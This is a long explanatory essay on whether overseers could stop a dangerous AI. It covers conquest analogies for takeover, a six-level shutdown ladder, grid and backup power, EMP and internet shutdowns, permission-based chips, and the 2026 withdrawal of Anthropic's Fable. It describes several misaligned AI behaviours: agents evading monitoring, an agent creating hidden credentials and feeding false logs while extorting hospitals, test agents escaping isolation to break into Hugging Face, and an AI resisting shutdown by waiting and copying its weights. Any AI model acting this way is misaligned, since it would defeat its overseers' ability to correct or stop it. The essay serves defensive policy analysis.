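For about six months nobody used it. The Spaniards took Moctezuma captive, by their own account, and gave orders through him. In May 1520, while Cortés was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival and the city revolted. The Aztecs burned the ships and removed the bridges. When the Spaniards fled on the night of 30 June, they lost hundreds of men and many more Tlaxcalans. But the survivors reached Tlaxcala, which took them in. Smallpox then swept through Tenochtitlan, killing Moctezuma's successor and much of the population. Cortés returned in 1521 with 13 new ships and tens of thousands of Indigenous troops,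 and the city fell on 13 August.

Camilla Townsend argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that Moctezuma was making a political calculation when he held off from fighting Cortés, and that the story that he took Cortés for a returning god grew up only after the conquest. Moctezuma had good information about the strangers. He might have lost many men in a battle near his capital, in full view of cities that resented his rule, and more ships could always come. Matthew Restall goes further in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), suggesting that Moctezuma deliberately brought the Spaniards into the city to study and control them. On either reading, waiting looked less risky than fighting on each day he had to choose, and an overseer who profits from a worrying AI system could easily reason the same way.

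In the essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compared Cortés with Francisco Pizarro, who overthrew the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He argued that in all three cases a small force with few resources and little knowledge of the region took over a great deal of territory within a few years. Each force's technology and cunning in war and diplomacy were better than its opponents', but not hugely so. An AI might therefore not need an enormous lead over humanity to take control.

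One objection is that Cortés did not conquer the Aztecs with only 500 men. Restall's earlier book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses that Indigenous allies far outnumbered the Spaniards, and many of them were fighting the Aztecs for reasons of their own. This makes the victory less lopsided but does little to weaken Kokotajlo's conclusion, since he counts diplomatic skill among the conquistadors' advantages and an AI could look for allies too. It does change which danger to look out for. Tlaxcala had fought Cortés hard in September 1519 and might have destroyed him, but its leaders decided he was more useful against their enemies. A company or government that kept a dangerous AI to use against its rivals would be making the same choice.

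The other common objection is disease. Smallpox contributed heavily to the Aztec defeat in 1521, and an AI may not have similar luck. But the epidemic reached Mexico only in 1520, so it can't explain why Cortés survived his first winter in Tenochtitlan. It also doesn't explain Albuquerque's victories, although holding a string of ports is much less than ruling an empire.

Another weakness is that Kokotajlo's three cases are all successful invasions. In 1517 Maya fighters in Yucatán attacked a Spanish expedition of about 100 men soon after it came ashore for water, killed roughly half of them and drove the rest back to their ships. This shows that early resistance could work, though not how often small invasions fail.

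### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In the wars Mack studied, the weaker sides won because their opponents had less at stake and faced opposition at home. An AI resisting shutdown might have neither weakness. If being switched off would end everything it was working towards, its stake would be total. It would also have no voters, conscripts or rival party to oppose it, unless different AI systems, or copies of the same one, wanted different things. The overseers' position is more like France's, because they have to weigh a shutdown against revenue, customers and the system's other uses. Applied directly, Mack's theory therefore predicts that the overseers would give up first.

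Guerrillas also rely on their enemy's restraint. Arreguín-Toft notes that they leave their farms and families within the enemy's reach, and finds that barbarism often defeats guerrillas in the field, even if it tends to ruin the political result for the side that uses it. France had to contend with its voters' views on torture. It isn't clear what would similarly restrain an AI with no concern for people.

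Delay may also favor the AI. In most of these wars it helped the weaker side, and Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's remark about Vietnam that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose". An AI that was still gaining abilities or spreading copies of its weights could also benefit from waiting.

Mack's theory assumes that the weaker side cannot threaten the stronger side's homeland, but overseers have an advantage here because an AI runs on chips in buildings that people own, guard and supply with electricity. Algeria's rebels had no comparable control over Paris. The Aztecs did have such control over Cortés in the winter of 1519, when his men were eating Aztec food on an island whose bridges the Aztecs controlled. They had lost it by the summer of 1521, when Cortés had ships on the lake and an allied state supporting him, and the Spaniards had cut the aqueduct that brought the city its drinking water.

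## Cutting the power and disabling the chips

Cutting the power to an escaped AI system would be a weak fallback at best. American officials might not know where the system was running or who could switch it off. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could cut the power quickly within the law. If the companies involved refused to act, the government would realistically have to go through the courts.

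They consider a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that somebody can identify, when no developer can shut down the software. They leave out civilisational emergencies, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles, and cover only the United States and only the places where models are in active use. They also exclude any AI agent (a system that acts on its own, for instance by logging in to accounts and running programs) that can move to new machines faster than people can find it and order a shutdown. They say that cutting off the hardware is unlikely to stop such an agent.

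### Six rungs

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses into six levels, in order. Disconnection from the grid comes last because it is the least precise and costs the most.

| Rung | Action | Who has to act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system and notice trouble | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
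| 2 | Take it off the network and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force others to cut its network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, the building's operator | There are many private parties to reach, one missed path is enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
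| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The first two rungs already look unreliable. In tests, AI agents have shown signs that they can get round monitoring, and they have obtained and used credentials that their operators did not know about.

Six rungs may still sound like plenty of insurance, since one successful stop is enough. Rung 1 only detects the problem, which leaves five ways to end it. If each of those failed half the time, independently of the others, all five would fail together one time in 32, or about 3%. But Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause several failures at once. It might deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, tamper with the computers that would carry out the order, or feed its operators false readings so that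 nobody thinks anything is wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it defeats all five stops in this way. The chance of total failure is then

$$0.2+0.8\times\frac{1}{32}=0.225$$

or about 23%, and more rungs of the same kind could never bring it below 20%. A new rung helps much more if it works without the people and computers that the system may have compromised.

The order of the rungs is also rougher than the table suggests. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (*AI Kill Switches*, 2026) point out that a measure of any type can be narrow or broad. A network measure can block one internet address or many, and a power measure can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Switching off one rack of machines might therefore disrupt less than cancelling every credential a company has issued.

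AI kill switches have been compared with the emergency systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. A plant's engineers can decide years beforehand which valve should close, but in an AI incident somebody first has to work out where the trouble is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. Afterwards, somebody has to check that the measure worked.

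### Finding the machines

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

Finding the agent is hard mainly because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each word fragment in the training data, while running the model takes about two per weight for each fragment it reads or writes. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion fragments. Using it to write a million fragments, enough for several long books, therefore takes about one 45-millionth of the computation used to train it.

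Meta used more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working together for weeks, to train the model. A compressed version of the finished model runs on one server with eight of them. The training cluster needed about 20 megawatts, which a utility would be very unlikely to miss, but the server needs only about 10 kilowatts, as much as a few household ovens. As Colgan and colleagues note, the sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, less visible and far more numerous than the sites that could have produced it. A list of the largest data centres would help identify where the next powerful model is being trained, but would be little help in finding one that had escaped.

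A model with millions of users is a different problem because it needs a great many servers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but no single switch exists for strong systems, which run across several computers. The company does know where its own servers are, whereas an escaped copy may be running in just one place that nobody has thought to check.

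### Running without the grid

Even cutting grid power to the right building may not stop its computers. Data centres have batteries that take over as soon as grid power fails, and usually diesel generators that start before the batteries run down. Owners install this equipment to keep serving customers during a power cut, and it works just as well when a government orders the cut.

Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In the summer of 2025, a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, the leading data centre region in the United States. Citing Virginia's environmental agency, Gottlieb reports in *Data Centers and Outages* that the data centres that the substation served used backup power for several days.

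The other example is much larger and much shorter. On 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing 3.8 gigawatts from the grid, more than the output of three large nuclear reactors. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that this was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic states. Reports that the data centres "tripped offline" mean that they disconnected from the grid. According to the Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026), a fault on a power line had led them to switch briefly to their backup generators. Nobody was trying to shut them down, so the event is little evidence of how long they could have kept running without the grid.

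PJM has the opposite worry to an AI overseer's, because it wants data centres to stay connected. When several gigawatts of demand vanish within seconds, power stations produce more than anyone is using, which can destabilise the grid. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, treats as the precedent a transmission line failure in Virginia in July 2024 that removed about 1.5 gigawatts of demand. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, investigated that event. After the 2026 event, PJM considered "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that both organisations sent proposals to federal regulators in November 2026.

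An official who disconnected all of a region's data centres at once would deliberately cause the same kind of shock. Grid operators would probably insist on disconnecting them in stages, which would take time and might give an agent some warning.

Somebody would then have to enter the building and turn off the generators, or stop the fuel deliveries and wait for them to run out. Entering the building requires either force or the cooperation of the operator, who could have switched off the servers in the first place. Waiting could take days, as the Loudoun fire suggests. In practice, disconnection from the grid is often a slow way of putting pressure on the operator at rung 4.

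Cutting grid power may also become less useful, because a utility cannot disconnect a site that is off the grid. Owens and Bazilian (2026) write in *As data centers go off-grid, utilities face new cost and planning risks* that by the end of the decade a meaningful share of new data centre capacity could supply some or all of its own power.

### An agent in a leased data centre

In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model for private use and adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations. It runs the agent on leased capacity in a colocation centre, a building where many companies keep their machines. The developer's contract restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware, so Rung 3 is useless from the start.

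Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach, and rung 2 fails as well. Then it starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent supplies it with false logs.

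The warning would probably have to come from outside. Suppose a hospital's accountant queries one of the invoices, and investigators trace the payments to the firm. The firm checks its logs and sincerely denies everything. The developer wants to help but has no access. The investigators need to find out which building the agent is running in, and the firm may be slow to tell them while it thinks they are mistaken.

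If the investigators get as far as the colocation centre, its operator could stop the agent within minutes by cutting the power to the leased racks. The generators could not keep the machines running, because the operator controls the wiring between them, and the building's other tenants would hardly notice. But the operator has a paying customer who insists that nothing is wrong, and it might have to pay damages if the investigators were wrong. A court order would protect the operator, but while lawyers prepared one, the agent would keep adapting faster than the people defending against it.

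The remaining options are worse in this case. Cutting every network path would require contacting every carrier that serves the building, and disconnecting the grid would affect all the other tenants while the generators kept the agent running. A technician stops this agent by opening a circuit breaker, and almost all the delay comes before anyone asks the technician to do it.

Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Some of the remedies look mundane and cheap. A colocation centre could record which customer's machines are in which racks, have a contact who answers at night, and sign a contract that protects it when it obeys an emergency order. These measures wouldn't help if the agent had already moved, but for the sort of agent in the example, they might save more time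 than a new switch at the substation.

### Last resorts with global reach

No single circuit breaker would be enough if copies of a dangerous system were spreading around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures that might work globally and that the United States could conceivably launch alone at short notice: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools that attack the rogue system. Vermeer assumes that the authorities have already judged the system an imminent and catastrophic threat.

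A nuclear warhead exploding high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could permanently damage small components connected to it. But a building with metal siding and no windows reduces the field inside to a tenth, so the same antenna would pick up 50 volts there. Large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded.

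Each explosion also covers a limited area. The field generally reaches full strength on the ground only if the explosion is less than 100 kilometres up, and it then stays above three quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, spaced out in time because the atmosphere has to recover after each one.

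The pulse might damage the power grid more than the chips, because long wires pick up more of its energy. It would then be an extremely destructive way of cutting the power, and some shielded data centres might still have working generators. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the option could make sense only against an existential threat, and only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting it. He suggests that cutting the power to a cluster of data centres would probably be better where the authorities know the targets.

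Shutting down the internet is meant to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- Routing. The large networks that form the internet's backbone could all withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but the United States would need control of almost all these companies at once, and many of them are foreign.
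- Names. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the more practical option. But stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
- Cables and exchanges. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest internet exchanges and some groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables, though, and satellites and private links would also remain.

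Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine it had reached, and organise that work without the internet. Meanwhile the shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety, military communications and the control systems of essential industries.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised programs against the rogue AI. He describes "digital vermin" that would multiply and use up the computing resources it needs, and hunter programs that would find and delete it. He considers both speculative and warns that they could get out of control. They also aren't exit moves, since a hunter program would have to outplay the rogue AI inside the computer systems where it operates.

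Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable and that governments need to plan together before a crisis. Vermeer calls the study preliminary, and it covers only a sample of options. But the difficulties are mostly physical and political, so a better plan would not make the explosions cover more ground or give one government control of foreign networks.

### Chips that need permission

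Every measure so far requires someone to reach the machine, or at least its surroundings. A *fail-closed* system stops unless someone keeps permitting it to run, so the overseer can shut it down by withholding permission, without having to find the machine or break through its defences.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how to build this into AI chips. He gives a simple reason for not relying on an "off" signal: there is no dependable way to send one to chips in an unknown location, behind shielding and with no internet connection. His design instead places thousands of small circuits called security blocks throughout each chip. Each block works like the dead man's handle on a train, which the driver has to keep holding down:

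1. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to an authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of countries.
2. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has fixed in its circuitry, and adds to a stored allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops performing some small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data inside the chip.

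Each licence matches one random number, so an old licence cannot be reused. The chip also contains no secret worth stealing, because the public key can check signatures but not produce them. An AI with complete control of a server's software could not change the key through it.

Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion on a chip like the H100. An attacker would have to use tools such as lasers, voltage spikes or ion beams to get past thousands of separate circuits on each chip without breaking the essential logic next to them. By contrast, an attacker in computer security usually has to succeed only once.

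The design would also make power cuts and internet shutdowns more effective. A chip's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so after even a brief power cut a machine could not restart without a new licence. During an internet shutdown, isolated copies of an AI would use up their allowance instead of waiting for the connection to return, but so would every legitimate machine whose owner could not get a licence another way.

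The most important remaining problem is that an authoriser may not notice that an agent is loose. In the Brown example, the firm is a verified customer with false but convincing logs, so an authoriser would have kept renewing its licences every week. An authoriser that knew an agent was loose but not which chips it was using would have to refuse licences to a whole region, a whole customer or everybody. Petrie suggests that later versions could tie licences to particular models or approved tasks, which might allow a more precise refusal.

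The design is also meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret project with around a billion dollars. Petrie does not aim to prevent someone from unlocking a single eight-chip server, though even that would be laborious.

The authoriser would be an attractive target, because an attacker could steal its secret keys and issue unlimited licences, or destroy every copy of the keys and permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to act together to use a key, and keeping protected backups in different places. These measures conflict to some extent, because each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

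### How long a licence should last

A fail-closed chip can also stop when nobody wants it to, because during a network outage the licences of well-behaved systems expire along with those of dangerous ones. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, so that people have time to restore the connection, use a satellite link or carry new licences to the site on a storage device.

But a system can keep running until its current licence expires, even if the authoriser refuses to renew it. An agent that has just renewed a seven-day licence gets another week. If the agent in the Brown example had broken into 300 organisations over six weeks, another week at the same pace would add 50. An hourly licence would stop the agent within an hour, but would require 8,760 successful renewals a year.

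Suppose each renewal has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing through some fault, and that a single failure stops the system. With $n$ independent renewals a year, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is

$$P(\text{wrongful stop})=1-(1-0.00001)^n$$

| Licence length | Longest run after a refusal | Renewals a year | Yearly chance of a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | 52 | 0.05% |
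| 1 day | 1 day | 365 | 0.4% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 8,760 | 8.4% |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 525,600 | 99.5% |

The harm from an 8.4% chance of a wrongful stop depends on where the faults occur. If they occur at the authoriser, there is an 8.4% chance that every chip relying on it stops at once, including those in hospitals. If each site has its own independent faults, 100 sites on hourly licences would have about nine wrongful stops a year in total.

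Accidental shutdowns become much rarer if licences last longer than the time between renewals. If a site renewed four-hour licences every hour, only four failures in a row would stop it, which would almost never happen if the faults were independent. But a single cut cable could block all four renewals, and a five-hour outage would still stop the site. In practice, a licence has to last at least as long as the longest outage that the overseer wants the site to survive, so stopping a dangerous system could take that long too.

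The allowance in Petrie's design counts operations rather than time, so "seven days" is accurate only at full speed. At a tenth of the speed, the same allowance would last ten weeks. Running slowly wouldn't help someone train a large model, since the total amount of computing stays the same, but it might suit an agent that mostly needs to stay present in other people's systems.

### What exists today

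Cloud companies can already suspend an account, limit a customer's access to chips or decline to run a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of how feasible measures involving chips are, classes this kind of control as deployable now and describes enforcement built into the hardware as "largely theoretical". Cloud access control works only on machines that the cloud company runs, and only while the company's own systems and staff remain trustworthy.

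Expiring licences might be available sooner if they were implemented in firmware, the low-level software that starts up and controls a chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that existing types of chip could support this within a year if they had certain common security features, and public documents suggested that the H100 did. These licences would be more vulnerable to physical attack, though Petrie thought such attacks might be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A manufacturer can install the firmware before selling a chip, but owners who already have the hardware could decline the update unless something forced them to accept it.

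The embedded blocks are only a proposal, and nobody can add them to finished chips. Petrie expects that designing and manufacturing the hardware would take years, and that replacing older chips would take longer.

He cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, and every chip sold from some future date had a lock, the unlocked chips would provide only an eighth of the total after two and a half years. That would seriously hinder anyone trying to train a leading model in secret. But if none of the old chips wore out, the unlocked ones would still have as much computing power as all the chips in existence when the locks were introduced, and an escaped agent might need only one server.

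## Withdrawing a model from use

A developer that runs a model on servers it controls can stop it without special chips or a power cut, because its software already controls which users can access each model. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, withdrew its newest model within five hours of a government order. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

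### What a developer can withhold

A developer can cut off users, keep a finished model unreleased, stop its own staff from using it, or delay training the next one, but none of these steps alone stops all use and training.

| What the developer withholds | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Users' access to a released model | Customers' work with it, including tasks in progress | Use inside the company, older models, rivals' models |
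| Release of a finished model | Use by the public | Use inside the company and by selected partners |
| Use inside the company | The model's work for its developer, such as research on its successor | Research by staff with older models, and customers' use if the model is already out |
| The next training run | Progress towards that particular model | Every existing model, and research on better methods |

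In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic limited its staff's use of one new model while it ran more tests and strengthened its monitoring, as Johnson reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

A model that no customer can reach may still do harm. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and then got out onto the internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Closing every customer's account would not have stopped them, because they were running for OpenAI's own test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.

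### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable was available to everyone, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked its requests and diverted those about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

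On Thursday evening Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. At least five other companies also called officials. Early on Friday the administration spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without providing details.

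The formal order, an export control directive, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred every foreign national from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

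Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. The reported method mostly consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It found several vulnerabilities, and Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities when it tried the method on them, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of the firm Luta Security, had seen the Amazon report and also thought the government's response was disproportionate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it.

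Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But if its tests were right, the withdrawal removed very little danger, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

The government may have had other reasons. It had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic for four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the defence secretary had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after the two sides failed to agree on how the Pentagon could use Claude. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

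On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after 19 days, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Perez points out that existing rules for stopping AI almost entirely neglect how a developer shows that it has fixed the problem and gets permission to restart.

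### Why the withdrawal worked

All four steps of an exit succeeded. Amazon noticed something, the government decided, Anthropic carried the decision out, and the models stayed off until the government reversed its decision. The last two steps were easy mainly because Anthropic alone controlled the weights. Three cloud companies also sold access to Fable, but no customer had a copy to restart.

Anthropic also obeyed the order the same evening, though it had refused an informal request that morning and went on disputing the order in public. If it had refused again, officials would have had to take the slow route through the courts that Colgan and colleagues describe. One person familiar with the affair told Axios that "Companies will not screw with the White House." That may be true of large American companies with a lot of business to lose, but it is less likely to be true of a foreign developer,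 or of one that believed its survival depended on the model.

The government feared what people might do with Fable, and the model did nothing to stay online, so the episode tested whether institutions could withdraw a passive model from its users. They could, within a day, but the result was crude. An order about foreigners cut off every American user as well, although withdrawal is supposed to be the selective option. The directive also left a gap, since it did not require Anthropic to keep its American staff from using the models.

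### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. The files take up roughly 600 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed requires a server with several specialised chips.

If a government ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K2.5, the company could close its own service and delete the download page. But anyone who already had the files could keep using the model and pass the files to others. Officials would have to find those people or their machines one at a time, and would face the same difficulties as in finding an escaped agent.

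Open weights are also hard to repair. Anthropic's remedy in June was a classifier that ran alongside Fable on its own systems. Someone running a downloaded model can leave out such a filter and retrain the model to remove the caution its developer trained into it. The developer of an open model can therefore realistically withhold something only before publication. This matters for the dispute over Fable because Kimi K2.7, a later Moonshot model, was among those that reproduced the flagged demonstration in Anthropic's tests. A government that considers an ability too dangerous for the public has to act before any developer publishes the weights of a model that has it.

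However, customers have a good reason to like open weights, because a letter from the US government cannot take away a model that a company runs on its own machines. Axios reports that after Fable was withdrawn, companies rushed to replace it with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. If some of these companies decide never again to depend on a model that someone else can switch off, each withdrawal will make the next one a little less effective.

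### Delaying the next model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay, and he said he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

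Customers kept access to all of Anthropic's existing models, and research continued. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving model capabilities to projects that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Amodei also announced in the same essay that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. During the wait, staff can still test the new model and use the previous one for capabilities research. Amodei called this an experiment. He wants legislation to require all the leading developers to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

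Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because staff and existing models keep finding better methods during the delay, and the postponed training run can use them.

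The 14-day wait does more, if Anthropic keeps it up for the whole period in which AI speeds up its own development. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can exceed 14 days because the wait applies again to each new model. The delay is still modest because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they do not confirm one another.

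Critics thought the measures far too weak. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposals to slowing down to 50, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he wrote that 85 would have been more accurate. A commenter below StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished one round of pretraining and need its chips for the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that was the case. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though the price may have moved for other reasons.

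Even a complete halt at Anthropic would end only Anthropic's game. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic stopped for good, a rival would probably match its best model within a few months. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei wrote that pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

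Amodei argues for acting first anyway because competitors copy good practices, partly because he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Some evidence supports this. In a September 2026 essay, he proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and Perez notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up its competitive position.

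### What a sudden withdrawal costs

Fable was withdrawn three days after its release, but developers still found that automated work had stopped partway through. Axios reports that the payments company Stripe had used it in early testing to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken its engineers more than two months by hand. A company that planned its work around that speed and then lost the model would have to use a weaker one or miss its deadlines. The damage was limited because no company had yet dismissed its engineers and the older models still worked.

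Withdrawing a model would cause more disruption once an organisation had rebuilt itself around it. Suppose a benefits office has 200 caseworkers who each decide 50 claims a day, and an AI system takes over the work. If the developer withdraws the system in the first month, the caseworkers can go back to deciding all 10,000 daily claims. Three years later only 40 of them are left, and they can decide 2,000. A 19-day suspension would then leave 152,000 people waiting for their money. The developer can still switch the system off as quickly as before, but whoever makes the decision now has to believe that the danger from the system is worse than those delays.

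Organisations of this kind are already adopting AI. Anthropic has announced a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services to build products on Claude for clients in finance, healthcare and the public sector, and another with DXC Technology to put Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that a forced shutdown could disrupt operations worldwide and that organisations need to plan for one.

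The obvious plan is to have a second supplier. If an office can move its claims to another company's model within a day, an overseer can stop the first model with little disruption. This works only while the other models stay online. If the danger came from something all the leading models had in common, and governments withdrew them together, customers would find no substitute. Losing a single model would therefore harm society much less than losing all of them, and the difference grows as more organisations give up doing the work by hand.

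### When institutions stop needing people

As people grow more dependent on AI, institutions may need people less. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence this way, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without people. Businesses need workers, whose wages make them customers that businesses want to please, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

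If AI did the work more cheaply, most people would lose the wages that make them valuable as customers. A strike would not hurt an employer who had AI workers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. People also could not easily use one institution to rescue another, because companies that had grown rich on AI could spend money to influence both politics and public opinion.

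According to this argument, the off switches might all still work, but the people who wanted to use them might no longer have enough influence to do so. There might also be no obvious moment to try, since each replacement of a person by a machine would be small and look sensible to whoever made it. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop learning a skill once they expect AI to take it over. The benefits office could therefore run short of trained caseworkers before its AI was good enough to replace them.

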